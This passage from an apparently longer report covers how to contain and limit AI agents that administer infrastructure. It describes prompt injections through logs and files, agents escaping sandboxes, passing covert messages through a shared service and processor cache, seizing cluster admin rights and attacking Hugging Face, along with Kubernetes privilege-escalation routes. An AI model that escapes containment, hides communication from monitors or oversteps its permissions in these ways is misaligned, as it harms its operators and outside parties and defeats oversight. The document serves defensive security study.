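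The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of trials on average (96% with GPT‑4o and 84% with GPT‑4.1). Both models are old now, and the difference between them suggests that better models resist more often, so the rate for current agents may be lower. Another language model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors.

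The attack still depended on what it told the agent as well as on the weakness of the models. The successful attacks gave the agent a false but plausible explanation of a fault, so following it looked like doing the job well. In a separate test on the combination that had been easiest to attack, ten standard prompt injections all failed, and the agent recognized the text as malicious in more than half of those runs.

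Pasquini and colleagues also saw agents add true details about the system to the false diagnosis, which made it more convincing. They expect this to help a bad repair get past human reviewers, though they did not test that with people. It is still a reason to doubt that human approval makes up for unreliable input.

Pasquini and colleagues' defense, AIOpsShield, replaces text that visitors can control before the agent reads the telemetry. During setup, it sends a marker text through the application's public interface and searches the telemetry for the marker to find the fields visitors can control. It then replaces the content of each such field with a neutral label like "User#12". The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the defense on, none succeeded, and the agents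 did their ordinary work about as well as before.

In Biba's terms, AIOpsShield raises the log's integrity by removing what outsiders wrote, so the agent can read it without dropping to a lower integrity level. The company then relies on the filter instead of the model's judgment, which is better because the filter is small enough for people to check. The filter can still miss a field that the setup did not find or a log entry with no regular structure, and it does not protect against a malicious tool or a compromised supplier. An operations agent with permission to reconfigure the telemetry system could also switch the filter off.

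### Graduated enforcement in AgentKernel

A sandbox applies the same limits to everything inside it, whereas Zou and colleagues propose limits that change with what the agent has read and what it is about to do. A program outside the agent handles all of the agent's model calls, tool calls and stored memories. It tags every incoming text with a rank based on its origin, highest for system instructions and lowest for unverified content. It also passes the text through a series of filters, from fast pattern checks to an analysis of the whole conversation.

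Before each tool call, the program uses the agent's identity, the tool's declared needs and the tags on the data involved to list the files and network addresses the call may use. The Linux kernel then enforces the list on the tool and on every program the tool starts. For example, an operations agent that had just read visitors' text could keep the ability to restart the shop but lose the ability to edit network rules, whereas a strict low-water mark would have removed both.

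AgentKernel also labels each memory separately, based only on the parts of the session that support it. Zou and colleagues describe a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. In their design, the preference stays trusted. If every memory instead took the lowest trust level and highest secrecy level found in the session, all of them would be untrusted and secret, and the agent could use hardly any.

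This makes the memories usable again but weakens the guarantee, because the program has to determine which text a memory came from, and any part of a language model's input can influence any part of its output. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could blur the boundaries between sources and obtain too high a label. Their fallback is the list that the Linux kernel enforces.

The fallback suits the coding agent better than the operations agent. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker has no kernel-level privilege to change the enforcement code, and they exclude attacks on the host's kernel. But an agent that installs kernel updates on its own node has that privilege as part of its job. AgentKernel is also still a design, and Zou and colleagues list its speed and its resistance to attack under realistic conditions as open empirical questions.

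### Track record

Suppose the operations agent has so far had permission only to restart pods, and has handled 1,000 alarms without doing harm. If every alarm carries the same independent chance *p* of harm, the probability of this record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is below 5% when *p* exceeds about 0.3%, so the company can be fairly confident that *p* is lower than that.

That estimate covers restarting pods. The company is now considering letting the agent remove nodes, and it thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent behaves well with few privileges and badly with many. Such an agent would have produced the same clean record as a safe one. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses doesn't change their odds, so the chance is still 5% after 1,000 alarms or a million.

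An agent that behaves well at a low trust level may behave badly at a higher one, even without a hidden motive. It may misunderstand something about nodes that never comes up when it restarts pods, and attackers have more reason to target it once it can do more. If the agent or someone steering it has a hidden aim, the obvious strategy is to behave well until the promotion. Bad conduct is far more informative than good conduct. If an agent deletes something without permission at a low level, that is a strong reason not to promote it.

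The agent may also have changed since it earned its record. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA pointed out in a panel discussion, reported in April 2026 by the open-source infrastructure publication Superuser, that an agent's past work may change its later behavior. Its memory grows, and its developers replace the model. Pooling the records of several agents provides less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, because copies of one model tend to share its faults.

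Kaiser also questioned whether anyone can rely on a sandboxed agent to report its actions truthfully. Janet Kuo, who maintains part of Kubernetes at Google, said that logging should therefore happen entirely outside the agent's sandbox. The operations agent can change the log collector's settings, so a clean log is weak evidence that the agent behaved well unless someone else controls the collection.

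A track record is better evidence for giving an agent more autonomy than for giving it more privilege. If people have checked 500 node removals that the agent proposed and found nearly all of them right, the record concerns the same action the agent would now take alone. The agent may still behave differently without a reviewer, or the reviewers may have approved proposals without reading them. Comparing the proposals with their outcomes guards against careless reviewers.

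### Evaluation and attestation

An evaluation can give the agent high privileges in a test cluster, where it can remove nodes and rewrite network rules without hurting anyone. This provides evidence of how the agent behaves with high privileges, which an ordinary track record lacks. But the result depends on whether the testers thought of the right situations. The agents in Pasquini and colleagues' study would have passed an evaluation that used only the ten standard prompt injections. A model may also recognize that it is in a test cluster and behave better there than it would elsewhere.

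Attestation is a cryptographic proof of which software is running. Hardware or a trusted service computes and signs a fingerprint of the program as it starts, and a remote verifier compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Zou and colleagues propose giving each agent an identity card that binds its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. The agent's signing key is kept outside the agent, so an impostor cannot pass as the agent just by claiming its name.

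A valid fingerprint shows that the agent now running is the one the company evaluated, which neither a name nor an API key can establish. It doesn't show that the agent works well, since a faulty agent also has a valid fingerprint, as does a sound agent that has just read a misleading log. The fingerprint of the harness does not cover a model that another company runs or the notes the agent has written since it started. Hema Bontha of NVIDIA told the panel that the open-source community still has to work on attesting an agent's state. Each update the operations agent installs also changes the fingerprints on the node. Someone other than the agent has to decide which new fingerprints are acceptable, or the agent would be certifying its own changes.

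Together, the three kinds of evidence can justify promoting a particular version of an agent for a particular set of actions, but they cannot show that the agent will handle every action at a higher level. Zou and colleagues argue that strong enforcement makes the decision easier because the operator only needs to know whether the agent could exceed its limits, not whether it would. This helps when the dangerous actions are outside the agent's permitted scope, but not when an agent that is allowed to remove nodes removes the wrong one.

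### Whether the agent's owner can trust the host

An agent's owner may also need protection from the cluster. If the contractor from the earlier example moved its agent onto the company's machines, the agent would bring the contractor's credentials and data belonging to the contractor's other customers. The company's kernel and hypervisor run beneath the agent and can ordinarily read and change everything in its memory.

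Stronger sandboxes don't solve this. The open-source project Kata Containers puts each group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so a program that breaks out of its container does not reach the host's kernel directly. Kaiser told the panel that the infrastructure's owner can still read the virtual machine's memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot obtain. It also measures what the machine contained at startup and signs the result. The contractor checks this attestation from its own premises, and only then sends the agent its credentials over an encrypted connection. Kaiser stressed that the chain must be unbroken from the hardware to the service, and argued that all the software in it must be open source, because otherwise outsiders cannot verify what it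 does.

The company could still stop the virtual machine, starve it of processor time or restart it from an old copy of its disk. It could also falsify the logs and measurements it supplies to the agent. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors by observing their timing or power use, and Zou and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

The protection also limits the company's own monitoring. If its administrators cannot read the agent's memory, neither can its monitoring software, so the company has to judge the agent by its network traffic, its requests to the API server and whatever else is visible from outside.

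The same technique could protect the company from its own operations agent. Confidential computing treats whoever administers the host as a possible adversary, and the agent does part of that work on this cluster. If the company ran its log store or approval service in a confidential virtual machine and kept the attestation checks and keys elsewhere, the agent could not read or alter that service's memory, even with full control of the node it runs on. The agent could still shut the service down, so the rest of the cluster would have to refuse the agent's risky requests whenever the service is unavailable.

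## Where a sandbox boundary must stand

A sandbox confines an agent only while the code inside it cannot alter or subvert whatever enforces the limits. On a single machine, the enforcer can be the ordinary kernel, a substitute kernel, a hypervisor or the processor's firmware. The less the sandboxed code shares with its host, the fewer flaws it can exploit to escape. More complete separation usually reduces speed, uses more memory or is less convenient.

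### What sandboxed code shares with its host

| Mechanism | What the code still shares with the host | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel filters (seccomp, Landlock) | the whole kernel, except what the filters block | the host's kernel and the filter rules |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | the kernel functions that gVisor itself uses | gVisor and those kernel functions |
| Lightweight virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | the hypervisor and a few emulated devices | the hypervisor, the device emulation and the processor |
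| Confidential virtual machines | the processor, its firmware, and time and memory that the host hands out | the processor and its firmware |

Suppose the coding agent runs the web shop's tests under kernel filters. Seccomp, a Linux feature, runs a small filter program whenever a process makes a system call. The filter can allow the call, refuse it or pass it to another process for a decision. It can read the call's number and raw arguments, but it cannot reliably check the file name that an argument points to. Landlock restricts file access with rules on directories. Before the untrusted code starts, the process gives up access to everything the rules do not list. Programs it starts inherit both kinds of filter and can tighten but not loosen them.

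These filters add little overhead because there is no second kernel to start. Some designs add a supervising process that decides on network calls, and communicating with it takes time. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) measured this communication with the two sides in separate containers on one virtual machine, and its speed stayed within 13% of that between two processes without containers. However, every system call the filters permit still enters the host's kernel, and a flaw there can defeat all the filters at once.

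gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the tests and the real one. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the tests' system calls and handles many of them itself. The Stack, a technology news site, explains that an attacker might have to compromise gVisor first and then use a second flaw to reach the host. The detour slows down work that makes many system calls, such as installing packages or compiling a large program, much more than it slows a long calculation. Some programs also fail because gVisor does not reproduce every feature of Linux. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for the code that Claude runs in the chat product claude.ai, and the files there last only for one session.

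A lightweight virtual machine, like those Kata Containers uses, gives the tests their own Linux kernel. Amazon's Firecracker creates such machines with only a few emulated devices. Code that takes full control of the inner kernel must still break through the hypervisor or an emulated device to reach the host. However, each machine needs memory for its kernel and time to boot, and its file and network traffic passes through an extra layer.

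Convenience features add code that can contain flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports a test in which GPT‑5.6‑Cyber defeated an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The conclusion was that such a machine has too large an attack surface, and that even running it with a display makes that surface larger.

Even an ordinary virtual machine can hide an agent from monitoring software. Business customers of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, found that their security software showed only one opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not live monitoring.

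Confidential virtual machines also shut out the host's administrator, but they run only on certain processors. Airlock uses two of these virtual machines to separate an agent from the program that supervises it.

All four mechanisms rely on someone other than the sandboxed agent to maintain the enforcing layer. The operations agent updates the nodes, so it maintains that layer itself in the first three cases, and also in the fourth if its updates include processor firmware.

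### The harness inside or outside the sandbox

A harness inside the sandbox shares its environment with the commands it runs. A command that gains full rights there can rewrite the harness's permission rules, read its credentials and change its records. Commands can't directly reach a harness outside the sandbox, but that harness has more access to the host, and the model's output can influence how it uses that access.

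Anthropic launched Claude Code with permission prompts for writing files, running commands and using the network. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, so Anthropic added a sandbox built from operating-system features. Inside it, the agent can read files and write within the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, leaving few enough that a person might read them. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

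In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. An injected prompt or a tired user's approval can therefore lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

In the first version of Claude Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside a virtual machine, and no component had the authority to grant an exception. Credentials stayed in the host's password store. The user chose which folders the agent could see, and an administrator could restrict that choice. Of the six main isolation mechanisms, two worked outside the inner kernel and would have kept working even if the agent had full rights inside the virtual machine.

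With the agent loop inside the virtual machine (VM), Cowork stopped working whenever the VM failed to start, and Claude could not help find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop out of the VM and left only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still limits which files and network connections the code can use.

This problem is more serious for the operations agent, because if its harness runs inside the sandbox and the sandbox breaks, nothing is left to repair it. Moving the harness to another pod on the same cluster would help with a crash, but the agent can change that pod too. Where the harness runs matters less than where the permission checks and credentials are kept. The harness can run inside the sandbox if a separate program outside decides whether to allow each connection and adds the real credentials. Running the harness outside adds little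 protection if the model can use it to lift any restriction.

### What an allowed destination grants

An egress allowlist lists the network addresses that code in a sandbox may contact. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API because the product has to call the model to work. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this with a malicious file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that enforced the allowlist checked the destination and let the files through because it was on the list.

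Anthropic concluded that adding an address to an allowlist allows every function the agent can reach through it, including functions nobody had in mind when they added it. Anthropic's fix is a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy has to be inside because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code that gained full rights in the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

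The hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor proved dependable in Anthropic's products, but the proxy the company wrote itself failed. Anthropic advises teams to look hardest at the parts they built themselves. This is a reasonable place to start, although OpenAI later found flaws in some of the standard parts too.

### A package service that many sandboxes shared

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a service outside the sandboxes, the small virtual machines where OpenAI ran model-written code. Many tasks had no internet access, but agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, an internal package service with limited internet access for downloads. The sandboxes were separate from one another, but they all shared this service.

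OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the service to reach the internet. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, which let them change a component that was supposed to limit them.

An OpenAI team noticed an agent's messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who later handled the incident did not know how significant this was. They reacted in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Then the evaluations resumed. By July 8, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuild, agents had already set up a new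 message board and regained internet access.

The evaluation that followed, ExploitGym, asked agents to exploit flaws in software. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, independently investigated the agents' behavior. OpenAI had meant to isolate the tens of thousands of agents in the runs fully from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had been given an impossible task by mistake.

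A shared board let agents use what other agents had found. On July 10, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access that it had collected from public places, so other agents could use them without searching. Agents also passed instructions through the board. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the others could continue without them.

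By July 19, agents also had administrator access to an OpenAI Kubernetes cluster that supported its virtual machine environments, and had reached secrets for its cloud accounts. OpenAI had deployed them as workload agents, but they had taken over the kind of infrastructure that an operator agent would be given on purpose. An alert that day about unusual credential use finally led OpenAI to stop the active runs.

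*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) considers the message board more broadly. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the agents had both parts of a worm, namely text that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the text on. Email or shared documents could carry the text in place of the package service.

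The two agents in the example company have separate containers, accounts and permissions, but both read the source code, and they may share a ticket system and an image registry. An attacker could trick the coding agent into leaving a note in the source code that the operations agent reads during the next alarm. Isolating either container more strongly would not prevent this.

### OpenAI's new containment

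In August, OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes and network controls. With these, compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the company had previously focused on monitoring internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every job that used tools. Its monitors did not run on the July evaluations. OpenAI estimates in retrospect that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

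Even after these changes, a model got out of the sandbox on September 20 through misconfigured DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses. OpenAI paused its frontier training and had its most capable models attack its own containment.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, 2026, says models in training no longer have live internet access. They practice browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages, and only authorized agents may communicate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI restarted training on October 1.

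The attacking models found flaws at several layers. Some escaped from the virtual machines. Others exchanged messages between isolated tasks by changing the contents of a processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and measuring how long the data took to load. Tasks that share a processor can communicate this way even if they share no file, network or service. OpenAI added monitoring to detect such attempts.

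OpenAI had also kept a few outside connections, for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as having found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". The vulnerabilities gave the agents limited forms of internet access. Sealing off an agent completely would prevent anyone from supervising it, because supervision requires metrics and logs to leave the sandbox, and the channels that carry them are also possible ways out for the agent.

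OpenAI's own summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), is more reassuring. OpenAI says the models found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, and that OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and a Docker project. It also reports OpenAI's warning that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet.

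OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) lists three layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate the job from the computer it runs on, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI says it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It plans to depend on containment most during training, when it knows least about how the model behaves, and to depend more on alignment once people use the model for practical work.

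That plan fits a training cluster, where stored web pages can replace the real ones. An operations agent could rehearse on a stored copy of the cluster it is supposed to repair, but its changes eventually have to reach the real cluster.

### Airlock's two virtual machines

Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock on the assumption that the agent has already taken over the kernel beneath it. They start from OpenShell, an NVIDIA program that routes all of an agent's connections through a supervisor. In OpenShell's usual setup, the agent and supervisor can run in separate containers on one machine, so an agent that breaks into the shared kernel can also take over the supervisor.

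Airlock puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The workload machine holds the agent, its tools and any sub-agents. The Airlock machine holds the supervisor, the policies, the real credentials and the logging. The processor and its firmware make each machine's private memory inaccessible to the other machine and to the host.

Two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files, connect the machines. The Airlock machine serves both. Their data passes through a region of memory that the firmware makes available only to these two machines, and the firmware delivers the signals that new data is available. The workload machine has no disk or network card of its own and may not share memory with the host. Once the two machines have installed the memory-sharing rules, neither they nor the host can change them.

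Suppose the coding agent in such a machine wants to download a package:

1. A small program in the workload machine intercepts the request and passes it through the network device to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the logging service records it in an external ledger before an encrypted web connection may open.
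4. The supervisor opens the connection from the Airlock machine. The agent has only a fake credential, which the supervisor replaces with the real one for approved destinations.

An agent with full control of the workload machine can skip the first step and forge its own requests. It gains nothing by this, because the supervisor treats every request as untrusted. The Airlock machine handles file requests similarly. It works out which file a path leads to, refuses paths that leave the permitted folder, and then applies the policy.

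If the processor, the firmware and the Airlock machine all work correctly, four guarantees follow. The file and network policies stay in force even after the agent takes over its own machine. The agent cannot directly read the credentials kept on the Airlock machine. The host cannot read or alter the traffic between the two machines. The agent cannot change or suppress the log, and records already in the external ledger survive even if the Airlock machine is later compromised.

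These guarantees do not prevent the host from stopping or delaying both machines. They also exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, and misuse of a remote service that the policy allows. Cowork's data leak was this kind of misuse, so Airlock might also have let the files out if its policy had approved the destination. The workload machine could still leak data through hidden channels. It contacts the host in a few situations, such as reading a device's settings, and could encode data in the values or timing of these contacts if the host cooperated. It could also use contention for shared hardware, much as OpenAI's red-teaming models used the processor cache.

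The trusted computing base is smaller than a whole host, but it includes much more than the 629 lines of firmware that Abdollahi and colleagues added for signals between the machines. The Airlock machine also contains a full Linux kernel, the supervisor and the programs behind the two devices, all of which must handle hostile requests correctly. Anderson's panel demanded complete analysis, which nobody could do for this much code. The design is still an improvement because the agent can reach this code only through two narrow interfaces.

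No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so the team measured speed on a development board that imitates them in software. They gave the agent framework OpenClaw 12 tasks and ran each six times. They compared Airlock with OpenShell in a single confidential machine for whole tasks, and with simpler single-machine setups for individual operations:

| Measurement | One machine | Airlock |
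|---|---|---|
| Whole task, average | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Local work within the task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Bulk network throughput between agent and supervisor | baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | baseline | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |

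Whole tasks slowed by only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The external ledger raised the average task time to 95.0 seconds. Each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for its record, and a task opened about 15 such connections. The Airlock machine also took one of the three processor cores and one of the three gigabytes of memory.

Airlock would probably slow an operations agent more than these averages suggest. Copying machine images moves large amounts of data, and repairing a database involves many writes that must reach the disk immediately. Both are among the operations that Airlock slows most. The experiments measured only speed, not whether the agent's answers were correct. The case for Airlock's security rests on analysis of its design, not on a test in which capable agents tried to break out.

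### Whether better configuration would have been enough

Abdollahi and colleagues cite evidence that agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines. One could object that these sandboxes were badly built and that a careful administrator would have prevented the escapes.

This reply has a lot of merit for the July incident. OpenAI let isolated sandboxes share a service that could reach the internet, and did not act on what one of its teams saw in May. Green writes that after the crash in July, the company rebuilt the service without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI also ran the evaluation without the monitoring it used elsewhere or the protections its customers get. In a later test, the standard harness and instructions from ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure during ExploitGym. The September escape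 happened through a simple configuration mistake.

In July, the agents combined flaws in the package service that nobody knew about, so careful patching could not have removed them. By October, OpenAI had hardened its environment and restricted its connections, but its models still found ways to escape from virtual machines and holes in nearly every remaining service. The projects that needed fixes included gVisor and Kata Containers, two tools that a careful administrator would choose.

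The October tests were harsher than ordinary use, since OpenAI told the models to break out and gave them enormous computing resources. But the July agents attacked without any such instruction. OpenAI has also said that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox limit, while a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Persistent agents can escape through flaws that were harmless when no agent searched for them.

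Good configuration is therefore necessary and very useful, but it does not guarantee that the boundary will hold. It left the October attackers without an easy route that they could also hide, which gives monitors a chance to catch an attempt in progress. The reply also assumes that a careful administrator configures the sandbox, which may be false for an operator agent, because the agent is the administrator on the company's cluster.

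### What the operations agent still has to reach

Suppose the company puts the operations agent's harness into Airlock on a separate machine that the agent does not manage. The policy lets the agent contact only the service that runs the model and the cluster's API server. The agent can't read its real credentials, alter its log or contact anything else, even if it takes over its own virtual machine.

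When the agent asks the API server to remove a node, the sandbox allows the connection because the server is on its list of permitted destinations. The supervisor adds a valid credential, and the ledger records the connection. If the agent has picked the wrong node, the web shop goes down even though every part of the sandbox worked as designed. A supervisor could inspect the request and reject all removals, but that would prevent the agent from removing the nodes it is supposed to remove.

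CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, the authority given to a gym's booking agent specified which service the agent could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. The API server poses the same problem on a larger scale, because it offers functions for nearly everything in the cluster.

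Some of those functions also take effect outside the sandbox. A pod that the operations agent starts through the API server does not inherit Airlock's restrictions, so an agent that cannot open a forbidden connection itself could start a pod that opens it.

A sandbox cannot take away an operator agent's authority to change the system it administers without also preventing the agent from doing its work. The sandbox can protect the credentials and force every request through one place. The API server must enforce the limits on what those requests may change, using rules the agent cannot edit.

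## Limiting the privileges of an agent that administers

The API server enforces a list of permissions for each account, but an administrator can use one permission to gain others. The relevant measure is therefore the agent's reachable privilege, meaning everything it can do by using its permissions in sequence.

### What the operations agent can reach

The search for everything an agent can change also works for permissions. It starts with the permissions of the operations agent's own account, *P*₀, and repeats one step until nothing new turns up:

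*P*ₖ₊₁ = *P*ₖ ∪ (the permissions of every account that *P*ₖ lets the agent use)

The calculation has to end eventually if nobody creates more accounts.

Permission to start pods usually adds the most to an agent's access. A pod can use any service account in its namespace and, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, can also mount the namespace's storage, settings and Secrets, which hold passwords and keys.

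The operations agent may create pods in every namespace. One of these is kube-system, where many add-ons run under the namespace's default account. Suppose an administrator once gave this account full rights over the cluster to get the add-ons working. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* includes the command for this, with a caution attached. (RBAC, or role-based access control, is the system of roles behind most Kubernetes permissions.) The agent's reach then grows quickly:

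| Round | What the agent does | What it can do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uses its own account | Manage pods, nodes, network rules and the log collector; read roles |
| 1 | Starts a pod in the payroll namespace that mounts the database password | Read and change payroll data |
| 1 | Starts a pod in kube-system under the default account | Anything the API server offers |
| 2 | Edits roles and removes admission checks through that pod | Make its new powers permanent |

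Although the agent's own account can only read roles, the agent can rewrite any role after starting one pod.

Removing the over-privileged account would not be enough. The agent could start a privileged pod, which has nearly the same rights on its node as the node's administrator, and take over the node from there. Several other Kubernetes permissions also reach further than their names suggest:

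| Permission | What it also allows |
|---|---|
| List Secrets | Reading their contents |
| Read the "proxy" part of a node | Running commands in every pod on that node, bypassing the audit log and admission control |
| Create persistent volumes | Access to a node's own file system |
| Change a namespace's labels | Loosening the pod security rules that apply there |
| Control admission webhooks | Reading, and in some cases altering, every object that enters the cluster |

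The node permission is easy to grant by mistake because an operations agent has good reasons to read data from nodes and "read" sounds safe.

The company can close these routes one at a time. It can let the agent create pods only in the web shop's namespaces and keep powerful service accounts out of those namespaces. Kubernetes recommends using namespaces to separate different levels of trust and treating any boundary within a namespace as weak. The company can also enforce one of the stricter Pod Security Standards, which block privileged pods. These standards don't restrict which service account a pod uses, so the company needs another admission rule for that.

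The agent's power over nodes also needs limits. If the agent can choose the software image for a new node, it controls every pod that later runs there, whatever permissions the agent has on pods, so someone else should decide which images are acceptable.

### Whether anyone can compute this in general

The calculation assumed a fixed set of accounts, but administrators create accounts, and new accounts can hold rights and pass them on. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a procedure can always determine if a right could leak in such a system.

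Their model uses an access matrix like Anderson's, with subjects as rows and objects as columns. Subjects also count as objects. Six basic operations change the matrix: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A system's rules are commands that check for certain rights and then carry out a fixed series of these operations. Starting a pod could look like this:

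```
command START_POD(agent, namespace, account, pod)
  if create in (agent, namespace) and
     contains in (namespace, account)
  then
     create subject pod
     enter use into (pod, account)
     enter control into (agent, pod)
end
```

The namespace has its own row here because the second condition requires one. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that did not contain it. The safety question is whether a right can leak, starting from a given matrix.

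Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every protection system, whether a right can leak. They did this by constructing a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and rights record the symbols on the tape and the machine's state. Commands carry out the machine's steps, and creating a subject lengthens the tape. One right leaks if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that always detected leaks could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

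According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question remains undecidable in monotonic systems, where nobody can take rights away. It is decidable if every command performs only one basic operation, but Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about the single-operation case, but the general result still holds.

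Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security is decidable in time proportional to its size, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts. This is the take-grant model. It replaces the matrix with a graph, in which an arrow from *x* to *y* carries the rights that *x* has over *y*. Only four rules can change the graph:

- **Take:** if *x* has the take right over *y*, it can copy any right that *y* holds.
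- **Grant:** if *x* has the grant right over *y*, it can give *y* any right that *x* holds.
- **Create:** *x* can create a new node and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up its own rights.

Rights can also flow against an arrow. Suppose *y* has the take right over *x*, and *x* wants a right that *y* holds over a file. First, *x* creates a node *v* with take and grant rights over it. Then *y* takes the grant right over *v* from *x* and uses it to give *v* the right over the file. Finally, *x* takes that right from *v*. In a graph made up only of subjects, one party can therefore obtain another's rights if take and grant arrows connect them, whichever way the arrows point.

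This only works if *y* cooperates. Assuming cooperation is pessimistic but reasonable, because a prompt injection can make an agent cooperate without its owner's consent. In this model, permission to start pods in a namespace acts like a take right over every service account there.

The 1976 undecidability result rules out a single test that works for all systems. Harrison and colleagues pointed out that it does not rule out a proof for one system or an algorithm for a class of systems. They compared the problem to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers can choose a grammar from a class that has a reliable test.

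A real cluster has finite memory and so a finite number of possible states, but there are far too many to check them all. Just 10 subjects, 10 objects and three kinds of right allow 2³⁰⁰ different access matrices. A cautious approximation takes much less computation. It fixes the subjects and objects, ignores every deletion and assumes that everyone cooperates. Rights can then only accumulate, so the calculation for this example ends after at most 300 additions. The approximation may report leaks that could never happen, but it will find every leak that the listed rules allow. It can still miss routes that nobody listed, such as a flaw in the kernel.

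The operations agent's access rules should be simple enough to analyze. The company should know every account the agent can use, and the agent should not be able to create new ways of passing on rights.

### What an administrator can hand on

Attenuation is the rule that a delegated permission may be narrower than the delegator's own but never wider. Kubernetes applies it to roles. An account that may edit roles can add a permission to a role only if it already holds that permission over at least the same area. The same test applies when the account binds a role to a person or program, which gives them the role's permissions. The API server enforces both checks even in clusters that use another system for authorization.

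The two exceptions are the "escalate" permission, which lets an account write rights it lacks into a role, and the "bind" permission, which lets an account grant a role without holding the rights in that role. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a user may bind three named roles within one namespace. This would suit an agent that sets up access for new developers. But the agent could also bind the most powerful of the three to itself, so all three count toward its reachable privilege.

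Attenuation also does not prevent escalation through pods. The built-in "edit" role in Kubernetes does not let its holders view or change roles, but it lets them run pods as any service account in the namespace. The check on grants does not apply, because the holder uses an existing account instead of granting anything. Attenuation still allows an agent with broad rights to pass on all of them, for example to a second account that keeps working after the agent's own credential expires.

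AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers a different control for administrators who create accounts. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a boundary as a policy that grants no permissions but limits what a user's or role's other policies can grant. The user or role can do only what both the boundary and those policies allow. In one example, a user named Shirley can do nothing, because her boundary allows only three services, for storage, monitoring and virtual machines, while her only policy lets her create users.

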